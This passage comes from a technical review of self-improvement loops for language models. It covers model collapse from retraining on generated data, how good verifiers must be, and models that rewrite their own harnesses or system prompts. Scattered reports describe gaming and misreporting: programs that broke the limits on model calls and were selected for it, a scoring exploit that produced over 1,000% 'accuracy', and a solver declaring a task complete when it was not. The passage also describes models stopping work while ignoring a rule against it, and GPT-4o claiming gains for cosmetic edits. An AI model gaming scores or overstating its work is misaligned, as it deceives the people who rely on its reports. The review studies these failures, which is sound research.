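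SDPO's advantage over GRPO was large for the bigger Qwen3 models but slight for the smaller ones. With Qwen2.5, SDPO beat GRPO on the 7B model but did worse on the 1.5B model. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that small models are less able to use feedback in the prompt to locate their mistakes. Combining the two methods helped Qwen3 0.6B but slightly hurt the 8B model. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) combines them differently, using GRPO for correct answers and SDPO for incorrect ones, because the quality of SDPO's guidance is limited by the quality of its teacher.

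This shows that a weak model can fail to benefit from good feedback. It is not quite a capability threshold, because a model that does worse than it would with GRPO may still do better than it did before training. The largest model compared had 8 billion weights, so the experiments do not show whether the advantage keeps growing in larger models.

With outside feedback, SDPO also made progress on problems that the model almost never solved unaided. For some of these, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts was below 3%. When trained on a single such problem, with feedback after each failure, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

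Because the teacher and the student are the same model, improving one can also improve the other, so gains could compound. In practice, updating the teacher added little. The student reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its starting weights and 50.6% with the best updating teacher. When the teacher copied every change in the student, training became unstable and the best score was 36.1%.

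## Model collapse from retraining on generated data

The loops in the previous section chose among a model's outputs before training on them. A simpler loop trains each new model on the previous model's outputs without selection. This usually leads to model collapse, a loss of quality and variety that grows with each round. Collapse can happen even to a model that fits its data as well as any model could, so it is a different problem from poor judgement.

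### How variety disappears

Suppose a program fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 people. The curve is a normal distribution, defined by a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The program draws 100 invented heights from this curve, throws away the real ones, fits a new curve to the invented heights, and repeats the process.

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average because the program measures spread around the mean of its own sample, and the sampled heights lie closer to that mean than to the true mean. With *n* samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/*n*. When *n* is 100, the factor is 0.99, so the expected variance falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds.

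A typical run loses more than this, because a few runs with unusually large variances pull the average up. In half of all runs, less than about 13% of the variance remains. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when calculating the variance keeps the average constant, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance in an individual run still falls to zero with probability 1.

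The mean also drifts, because the loop never uses the real heights again. After 100 rounds of the uncorrected version, the mean has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Rare cases disappear first. The next table compares the original curve with one that has the same mean but only 37% of the variance.

| Distance from the mean | Share at the start | Share after 100 rounds | Reduction |
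|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 original standard deviation | 31.7% | 9.8% | 3-fold |
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 0.095% | 48-fold |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 0.00007% | 3,800-fold |

Words can disappear in the same way. Suppose a very simple language model learns only how often each word occurs. If a word is missing from one round's sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it can never return. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that a word that occurs λ times in the original text survives *k* rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/*k*). The paper's more exact formula gives a word that occurs once about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, and a word that occurs ten times about an 82% chance.

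The same results imply that collapse can be slow. The number of rounds before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred initially, and the number before a normal distribution loses its variety grows in proportion to *n*. With millions of samples per round and nearly perfect fitting, sampling error would do little damage for many rounds. But more samples do not eliminate two other sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identify: models that are too limited to represent the data, and training procedures that find an imperfect fit.

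### Replacing or keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28. When every round included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

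The generated text also drifted off the subject. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. They conclude that developers need continued access to data that language models did not generate.

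In their main experiment, generated data replaced the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that data on the internet accumulates, so new models can train on old and generated text together. They trained sequences of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch, either on the latest generated stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals.

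For a model with 9 million weights, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) started at 1.82. When the researchers replaced the earlier stories with newly generated ones each round, the error rose to 2.39 in the fourth round and 2.91 in the tenth. When they added the new stories to the earlier ones instead, it fell to 1.74 in the fourth round. The amount of data explains only part of this difference, because the error still rose to 2.18 when the researchers replaced the stories but generated as many as the accumulated set contained.

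The slight improvement with accumulation probably came from longer training, since larger datasets meant more training steps. The error fell most, from 2.56 to 2.28, in a version that had started with a fifth of the stories. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated images of faces. Its error still rose, though slowly, and details such as glasses became rarer.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so the "real" data in this experiment was machine-generated. It could still prevent collapse because it came from outside the loop and contained information that the small models would otherwise have lost.

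### The regression bound

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that accumulation limits the error in linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. Each round, the current model generates *T* new outputs with random noise of variance σ², and a new model learns from them. If there are *d* inputs, the expected error of the first model is

*C* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

Earlier work had shown that if each round's data replaces the last, the error after *k* rounds is *Ck*, which grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the error is

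*C*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²) ≤ *C*π²/6

The noise from round *k* affects only a fraction 1/*k* of the data, and squaring that fraction gives 1/*k*². The sum never exceeds about 1.64, so the error stays below 1.64 times its starting value however long the loop runs. With ten inputs, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, *C* is 0.1, and the errors are as follows:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
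|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated data only | 0.100 | 1.000 | 10.000 | none |
| Latest generated data, in growing amounts | 0.100 | 0.293 | 0.519 | none |
| All data so far, including the original | 0.100 | 0.155 | 0.163 | 0.164 |

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the inputs are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. It also requires *T* to be at least *d* + 2 and assumes that each round reuses the same inputs with fresh noise in the outputs. Real language models meet none of these conditions exactly. Even in this favourable case, accumulation only limits the damage. Every round after the first makes the model slightly worse, so the loop does not produce self-improvement.

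Both sides of this debate also leave out quality control. *Context Collapse* (2026), a thesis on the mathematics of repeated model fitting, points out that developers are unlikely to adopt a model that performs worse than its predecessor. People also prefer to generate content with better systems, so those systems have more influence on future training data.

### How much real data is enough

Collapse theory does contain thresholds, and one of them involves the quality of the starting model. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a loop that retrains a model on a fixed set of real data mixed with its latest outputs. They proved that the loop is stable if the starting model is close enough to the best model of its kind and

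λ(1 + *L*ε/α) < 1/2

Here λ is the number of generated examples for each real one, and ε is the distance between the real data and the output of that best model. The constant *L* measures how much the curvature of the training objective changes with the data, and α measures how sharply the objective peaks at the best model. The condition allows fewer than one generated example for every two real ones if ε is zero, and fewer than one for every three if *L*ε/α is one half. A kind of model that fits the real data less closely, even at its best, therefore needs a larger share of real data.

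This condition guarantees stability, but a loop can be stable without meeting it. An image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, remained stable with equal amounts of real and generated data, a ratio twice the largest the theorem allows. The same type of generator trained on a set of faces was stable only when λ was below 0.5. When Bertrand and colleagues used no real data, every model they tested got worse.

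In the theorem, a stable loop brings the model back to the best fit that unlimited real data would give. When ε is zero and λ is 0.25, each round reduces the remaining distance to at most about a third of its previous value. The loop can correct small errors in the starting model, but it cannot improve the model beyond that best fit. The threshold therefore separates recovery from possible collapse, so it differs from a capability threshold, which marks where a loop goes from making the model worse to making it better.

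There may be no minimum share of real data needed to prevent collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, for normal distributions, any fixed share above zero is enough. Even a share that shrinks towards zero is enough if it shrinks slowly. But the estimates improve more slowly with less real data, so a loop with very little could perform badly for a long time before it recovered.

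### How good a verifier must be

A verifier can also bring in outside information. Rearranging the threshold that Feng and colleagues found for a classifier trained on filtered labels shows how good the verifier must be. With a generator of accuracy *p*, the verifier's acceptance rates for correct labels (*a*) and wrong ones (*b*) must satisfy

*a*/*b* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

A more capable generator can succeed with a weaker verifier. If the generator is right half the time, the verifier needs to be only slightly better than chance. If the generator's accuracy is 0.35, the verifier must be more than 1.9 times as likely to accept a correct label as a wrong one, and if it is 0.08, more than 11.5 times.

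Feng and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that calculated eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. The network was within 1% of the right answer on 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close on 60.4% of problems, but the candidate it ranked highest was that close on only 19.2%. A new network trained on ten million unfiltered answers was less accurate than the original, while perfect filtering nearly doubled the accuracy. Filtering with a verifier that accepted all the correct answers and slightly more than half of the wrong ones was enough for the new network to match the original.

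A more capable model was not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write summaries of news articles and then trained it on a selection of them. Selecting the summaries that were most predictable to Llama 2 produced a model better than the original. Selection by Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random. Some of the articles were not in Llama 2's earlier summary training, so the improvement did not come from selection alone.

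### Verifiers with consistent errors

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines many rounds of retraining on generated data filtered by a biased verifier. The verifier accepts data that is roughly consistent with its own estimate of the truth. At first, filtering makes the model more accurate by removing random errors. But each round also moves the model closer to the verifier's estimate, where it eventually settles.

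*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) points out that this analysis reduces to estimating several separate numbers, so one number can illustrate it. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and each round halves the model's distance from 10.5. The table shows the model's error for three starting estimates, ignoring random noise.

| Starting estimate | Error at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
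|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 9.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The first model improves throughout. The second improves for two rounds, passes the true value and then gets worse, but still ends up better than it started. The third starts out more accurate than the verifier, so every round makes it worse. As with repeated revision at fixed rates, all three models converge to the same point, and the loop helps only those that start below a certain level of accuracy.

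With a stricter verifier, the model reaches the same limit sooner. If the verifier's estimate is exactly right and the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges to the truth. Unlike Feng and colleagues, who found a sharp switch between success and failure, Yi and colleagues found that the outcome changes smoothly with the size of the verifier's error.

They tested the prediction on a model that generates handwritten digits. The generator trained first on 500 real images, then for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's best score on a measure of distance from real images was 21.17, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on the same 60,000 images scored 17.56. Much of the improvement probably came from information in the verifier's additional real images. With verifiers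 trained on fewer images, progress stopped early or the generator got worse.

Occasional access to correct verdicts can prevent some of this damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with verifiers that make systematic errors, and finds that longer training does not reliably overcome those errors. Using a perfect verifier every tenth step mostly prevented training from levelling off early. In a case where performance collapsed, preventing the collapse required a perfect verifier every second step.

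### Repeated pre-training of OLMo-2

Many early collapse experiments used very small models, so the models' weakness could have caused the collapse. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, using the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, a family of open language models whose original training text is public.

In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens of text and then trained on them. It generated each text either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from its original training data. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

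| Model | Tokens in prompt | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The average fell in every round under all six conditions. Perplexity on the original training text ended up worse in all six, although it temporarily improved in one, from 9.607 to 9.316 after the 13B model's first round without a prompt. Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering the 7B model's text by how predictable it was to the model. Keeping the middle third left the average at 59.9 after one round, so filtering prevented a loss but produced no gain.

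To check whether the extra training itself was harmful, the researchers trained the same models on a billion tokens from existing training collections. The 7B model's average rose to at least 60.6. The 13B model's stayed at 65.3 with one collection and fell to 65.1 with the other, compared with 64.5 after training on its own text. Training on generated text therefore gave worse results than training on existing text, but by less than a point for the 13B model.

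The researchers also had GPT-4o compare the generated text with the original training data. When the 7B model wrote without a prompt, GPT-4o picked the original text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. Differences in variety between the generated datasets did not consistently match the changes in test scores, so the researchers consider poor quality a more likely cause of those changes than low variety.

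They conclude that collapse is inherent to this kind of training and not caused by weak base models. They attribute successful self-improvement to procedures designed by people, which bring outside knowledge into the loop. The second claim goes further than their experiment, which did not include a loop where a model judges its own answers to a fixed set of questions. Such loops have produced gains, although people usually chose the questions and wrote the judging instructions.

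### Weak models or missing information

In the TinyStories experiments, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the damage from replacement by only about a fifth. If low capability caused collapse, the larger model should have lost much less. The error of the Llama 2 model with 12 million weights rose by 0.66, from 2.06 before replacement to 2.72 in the fourth round. The error of the version with 126 million weights rose by 0.53, from 1.71 to 2.23 after rounding. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also varied how much training the first model received, and later rounds followed the same pattern.

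In the OLMo-2 experiment, the stronger 13B model's average fell by 1.7 to 2.2 points over three rounds, while the 7B model's fell by 0.9 to 1.5. The 13B model also trained with a higher learning rate, so each update could change its weights more, and its greater loss may not be due to its size. Results from two models also cannot rule out a threshold far above 13 billion weights, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that larger systems might behave differently.

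The normal distribution example is stronger evidence than either experiment, because collapse occurs even when the model has exactly the right form and training is perfect. Collapse is therefore better understood as a separate failure caused by missing outside information than as evidence of a capability threshold. Each round of retraining loses some of the information in the original data, and a more capable model cannot recover facts that are no longer in its weights or training data.

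Capability still affects how much outside information a loop needs. In the classifier that Feng and colleagues studied, a more accurate generator can work with a less reliable verifier. In the theorem of Bertrand and colleagues, a kind of model that fits the data better can tolerate more generated data. A model just below a capability threshold could therefore cross it without becoming more capable if it had more real data or a better verifier.

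## Models that rewrite their own harness

When a model edits its own harness, it usually attempts real tasks and receives feedback on which attempts failed. Retraining on generated text lacks this outside information. The weights stay fixed, so model collapse cannot occur, but a bad edit can still make the whole system worse. In an early experiment, the loop helped a strong model and harmed two weaker ones.

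### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, centres on a program called an improver. An improver takes another program and a method of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. Each round has three steps:

1. The current improver receives its own source code as the program to improve.
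2. It asks the model for new versions of that code and scores them. A version's score is the average quality of the solutions it produces when it tries to improve programs for a sample task.
3. The version it returns becomes the improver for the next round.

The main task was to find the hidden rule that labels strings of ten bits. The rule picks out some of the positions, and a string's label is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. Some labels in the training examples are wrong, and the program must predict the correct labels of new strings.

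With GPT-4, the average score on new instances of this task rose over the first three rounds in five runs, but it fell with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open model. Only three of 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained 3% or more.

GPT-3.5 started at 65% with the original improver, compared with 61% for GPT-4, whose more elaborate programs ran out of time more often. The later difference between the models therefore came from how well they edited the improver, not from how well they did the task beforehand.

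Some of GPT-3.5's edits harmed the improver but not the solution to the task. One strategy was to randomly replace text in a small share of a program's lines. If each line has a 1% chance of damage, a ten-line solution stays unchanged 90% of the time, but a 60-line improver only 55% of the time. The task score can therefore stay high while the improver, which has to make the next edit, breaks down.

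In other runs, most of the proposed changes made solutions worse, so the best-scoring improver was one that accidentally returned its input unchanged. Such an improver also returns its own code unchanged, so progress stops. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Performance declined more slowly with Mixtral because many of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

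Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of the better improvers GPT-4 had produced after four rounds on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. The table shows the scores in per cent.

| Task | Original improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Hidden rule with no wrong labels | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| Dividing a network (maxcut) | 58.7 | 74.2 |
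| String puzzle | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6 | 22.1 |

The improver had evidently acquired search methods that work on more than one problem. The method GPT-4 proposed most often was to keep a list of the best attempts and refine them. Part of the benefit did not require self-improvement, since a hand-written improver that repeatedly built on its best attempt scored 64.2% on the original task.

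### Writing updates

STOP's scores combine two abilities, writing a useful edit and using it afterwards. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured them separately. A solver model attempts a batch of tasks, then a writer model reads the records of those attempts and updates the harness before the solver starts the next batch. The researchers varied the writer while keeping the solver fixed, then did the reverse.

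The writers edited only text, and mostly wrote skills, which are procedures that the solver can load when it needs them. The three benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), MCP-Atlas (tasks that require combining several online tools) and SkillsBench (a mix of practical computer tasks). The table shows how many percentage points each writer's updates added, averaged over three solvers: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B.

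| Writer | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, averaged 3.9 points over the three benchmarks, compared with 4.4 for Opus. Qwen3-32B fixed only 3.6% of the software bugs as a solver without updates, but the skills it wrote helped other models fix more of them than Opus's skills did.

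A model with little ability at a task can still write a useful skill for it because it sees the whole record of an attempt, including the outcome. On one SkillsBench task, Opus failed because its program did not select the events that mark the end of a job. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill for the task. Both skills set out the same five steps, and Opus solved the task with either one.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to write harness updates does not vary with its base capability. Their evidence is good for software bugs, where the differences between writers are small compared with the gains. On the other two benchmarks the average gain was only about 2 points, so a spread of 3 points is large. On MCP-Atlas, Opus's updates raised scores by more than three times as much as Qwen3.5-9B's. On SkillsBench, the smaller model's lead over Opus is about four extra successes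 in 258, which could easily be chance.

### Making use of updates

Differences between solvers were much larger. The next table gives each solver's best result with any of three writers. The loading and following rates come from SkillsBench, where another language model judged whether a solver had followed the skill it loaded.

| Solver | Software bugs fixed before | Gain | Gain on SkillsBench | Runs that loaded a skill | Loaded skills followed |
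|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 5.8 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 1.1 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 15.1 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 5.8 | 96% | 76% |

Mid-strength models gained the most on software bugs. A lack of room for improvement, the explanation Lin and colleagues give, accounts for only part of the strongest models' small gains. Qwen3-235B fixed 24% of the bugs it had previously missed, while Opus fixed 10% of its own. The bugs a strong model misses are probably harder and less likely to be fixed with a page of advice.

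Qwen3-32B had the lowest starting score and the most room to improve, but it gained only 4.4 points. That increase, from 18 bugs to 40 out of 500, was still the largest of any model relative to its starting score.

Lin and colleagues trace Qwen3-32B's difficulties to failing to load skills and failing to follow them once loaded. In one run, the model identified the right skill but buried the request to load it inside a longer command, which the software rejected. It also failed to follow a skill for turning an essay into an audiobook, which listed several speech programs to try in turn. When the first attempt failed because a file was missing, the model never tried the other programs and eventually declared the task complete.

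Weak models also drifted from their instructions as a task went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. Multiplying the rates at which each model loaded and followed a skill suggests that Qwen3-32B did both in about 4% of its runs, compared with 72% for Opus.

These failures look like a capability threshold for using a harness, similar to the one that kept Vicuna from following the steps of Self-Refine. But they do not predict which models gained on SkillsBench, the benchmark where the researchers measured the failures. Qwen3-32B and Opus both gained 5.8 points there, or five tasks out of 86, while Qwen3-235B gained almost nothing despite loading skills as often as Opus. So the threshold is plausible for software bugs but unproven elsewhere.

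### Why STOP and the later study disagree

In STOP, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral made their own harness worse, while in later work a model with 9 billion parameters wrote updates nearly as useful as those of a leading model. One likely reason for the difference is that the STOP models rewrote code, where one faulty line can break the whole program. The later models wrote advice, which a capable solver can ignore if it is wrong.

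*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which text and code affected a solver differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash often stopped work on a bug without having changed or tested anything. After a written rule forbade this, the share of such runs on an unfamiliar code base rose from 15% to 30%. A check in the harness code that blocked the model from stopping reduced the share to zero. The set had only 20 bugs, so the rise may be chance, but the rule clearly did not work. Because solvers can ignore text, a poor writer's mistakes in it are safe, but text also does little for a solver that follows instructions badly.

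In STOP, one mistake could also lead to another, because a damaged improver had to make the next edit. The later study lacked this feedback path because Lin and colleagues gave their writers fixed instructions, so a bad skill could not impair the writer.

STOP's loop declined even though it used a score to choose between versions, while the loop in the later study applied each update directly and did not decline. The difference in results therefore can't be explained by an evaluator screening out bad updates.

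The 9-billion-weight model may be above the ability threshold that GPT-3.5 failed to reach. Qwen3.5-9B appeared in February 2026, more than two and a half years after the version of GPT-3.5 used in STOP, and small models improved greatly in between. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that writing quality is flat only above a floor, which they put at about 32 billion weights for skills and prompts. Qwen3.5-9B's results do not fit a floor at that size, but they are compatible with a floor in ability that recent small models have passed.

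The existing results cannot separate these explanations, because no model took part in both experiments. An informative test would have GPT-3.5 write skills and Qwen3.5-9B rewrite STOP's improver. Among strong models, at least, the choice of writer can matter little even for code. In *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five leading models, but no weak ones, write harness code for the same solver. With a simple method that gave the writer all the earlier results, the solver's scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged only from 56.6% to 59.0%.

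### Testing edits before keeping them

A loop can filter out bad edits by testing each one before adopting it. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three open models each improve its own harness this way. The model runs a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The system tests every edit on those tasks and on a second set whose records the model never sees. It keeps an edit only if the number of successes rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

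The table shows success rates in per cent before and after, for both sets combined. Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains command-line tasks, and AppWorld contains tasks that involve several everyday apps.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

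Every model improved on all three benchmarks. Qwen started with the lowest score on each and gained the most on two of them. Its edits to the harness addressed its own habits. On one task, it had originally written the required program, failed to edit it, and then deleted it. An added instruction to create any missing file immediately after an error led it to rebuild the program and finish the task.

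The acceptance rule discards nearly any edit that would have produced a loss, so nine gains out of nine are not as surprising as they seem. The choice of which edits to keep also depends partly on results from the second set of tasks, so that set is not an independent test, and an edit that scores well on it by luck is more likely to be kept. The smallest gain on that set, GLM-5's on SWE-bench Verified, was one extra success in 66 attempts.

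Testing lowers the capability a model needs to improve its own harness. Suppose one edit in ten helps and the other nine do harm. A loop that adopts every edit will get worse, but a loop with a reliable test will keep only the good one and improve. This is filtering applied to edits instead of answers, and it relies on outside results rather than the model's own judgement, which is often poor.

Independent tests also show gains, although smaller ones. Meta-Harness, a 2026 system, gives a coding agent the code, scores and full records of all earlier harness versions and lets it write new ones. In a comparison where GPT-5 mini both wrote the harnesses and solved the tasks, Meta-Harness raised the average on three benchmarks from 33.2% to 39.5%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reached 44.6% from nearly the same starting point. Their method links each observation to a proposed explanation, an edit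 and a result, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct what earlier rounds established. They looked at the test scores only after choosing the final harness.

The detail of the feedback matters as well as its accuracy. Shah and Kathrotia report that when the writer in Meta-Harness saw only scores or short summaries, the search stalled near its starting point. The writer can tell from a score that a version failed, but it may need the full record to find out why, for example that the solver lost track of its working folder halfway through.

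Repeated testing on the same tasks also risks overfitting. In another system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, unrestricted editing produced the highest score on the development tasks but almost no gain on unfamiliar benchmarks, and it had more than twice the computing cost per task.

In the researchers' own experiment, a stronger model wrote the harness for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 40 bugs kept out of the search, the original harness solved two, a complete rewrite without testing solved 17, and a harness built through a series of tested edits solved 16. Testing did not improve accuracy here, but the tested harness used about a tenth as many tokens per task. When the researchers used both new harnesses with a stronger solver, the tested one solved 15 bugs and the untested one solved 12. With so few bugs, neither difference between the two is strong evidence about accuracy.

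A test also has to be hard to cheat. Zelikman and colleagues once found an "accuracy" of over 1,000%, because a program had returned its predictions in a format the scoring code did not handle. When they did not enforce the limits on model calls, programs that broke the limits scored better and so were selected.

### A frontier model editing its own harness

The Self-Harness models could change only certain parts of their harness, and the system organised the evidence for them. Xu (2026) removed most of this support in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*. Each model started with a 49-line harness, attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the unsorted records, and was free to edit any part of the code. It ran on the same harness while editing, so an improvement could help with later edits as well as with the tasks.

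The only checks were technical, such as whether the new harness ran. No one compared its score with the old harness's. After five rounds, Xu tested the resulting harness on tasks the loop had not used.

| Model | Original harness | After five rounds | Change (95% interval) | Harness built by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) | 59.6% |
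| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 54.8% |

The two stronger models matched Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had built. The weaker model in each family did worse, and Luna ended well below its starting point. These 2026 models repeated the pattern in STOP, where code edits helped strong models and harmed a weak one.

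Luna's decline began when it added code that deleted older parts of the history, a reasonable step because a long task can produce more text than a model can take in. The code also deleted information that the model still needed, including users' requests, and runs became longer as the model searched for what it had lost. Luna interpreted the longer runs as pointless repetition and deleted more. Over three rounds, it cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%.

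Comparing scores before and after each edit would probably have caught this. Sol made a similar mistake, deleting customers' requests in a set of banking tasks, but its other edits more than made up for it.

These results are consistent with a capability threshold for unsupervised code editing, but they don't show where it would be. Flash started within a point of GLM-5.3 and gained much less, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Flash and Luna scored almost the same with the engineers' harnesses, but Flash then gained slightly while Luna lost nine points. Xu ran the loop only once for every model except Sol. Sol's three runs ended within a point of one another, but a weaker model's results may vary more because one misreading in the loop can lead to the next.

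### Rewriting prompts without a score

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, with no outside results to guide them. Each model started from a blank prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations of its own design, and either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished. In one condition, each model was asked to create a better version of itself and had to decide what "better" meant.

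Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always stopped on their own, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and Stroganov let another continue for 101 rounds. The prompt stayed between about 200 and 300 words throughout, but its vocabulary kept changing. In round 50, GPT-4o claimed a significant improvement after replacing words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" in the same eight sections.

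Stroganov tested whether the changes had any effect by generating new answers under the old and new prompts and asking a judge which was better. A preference counted only if the judge chose the same answer when the order of the two was reversed.

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
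| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o's loop stalled, though it never appeared to. GPT-5.1 is the newer and more capable model, but its loop made its answers worse. Its prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers that the earlier prompt produced.

Opus had the best result, but most of its gain came from its first prompt, which was compared with a blank one. The two Claude models made only six later changes between them, of which two improved results, two worsened them and two made no difference. Across all the models, the first prompt beat the blank one in nine of 16 comparisons.

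Each model under test was its own judge, so some of GPT-4o's 20 ties may reflect poor judgement instead of equal quality. Poor judgement would also have affected the loop, because GPT-4o relied on it to choose its prompts. It adopted over 96% of its drafts, whereas Opus rejected 72%.

### One-off gains and compounding

Most of the successful edits fixed a specific defect. All four of Xu's models shortened overlong output and old history in the first round, and all had added time limits on commands by the second. Each of these repairs can produce a large gain, but only once.

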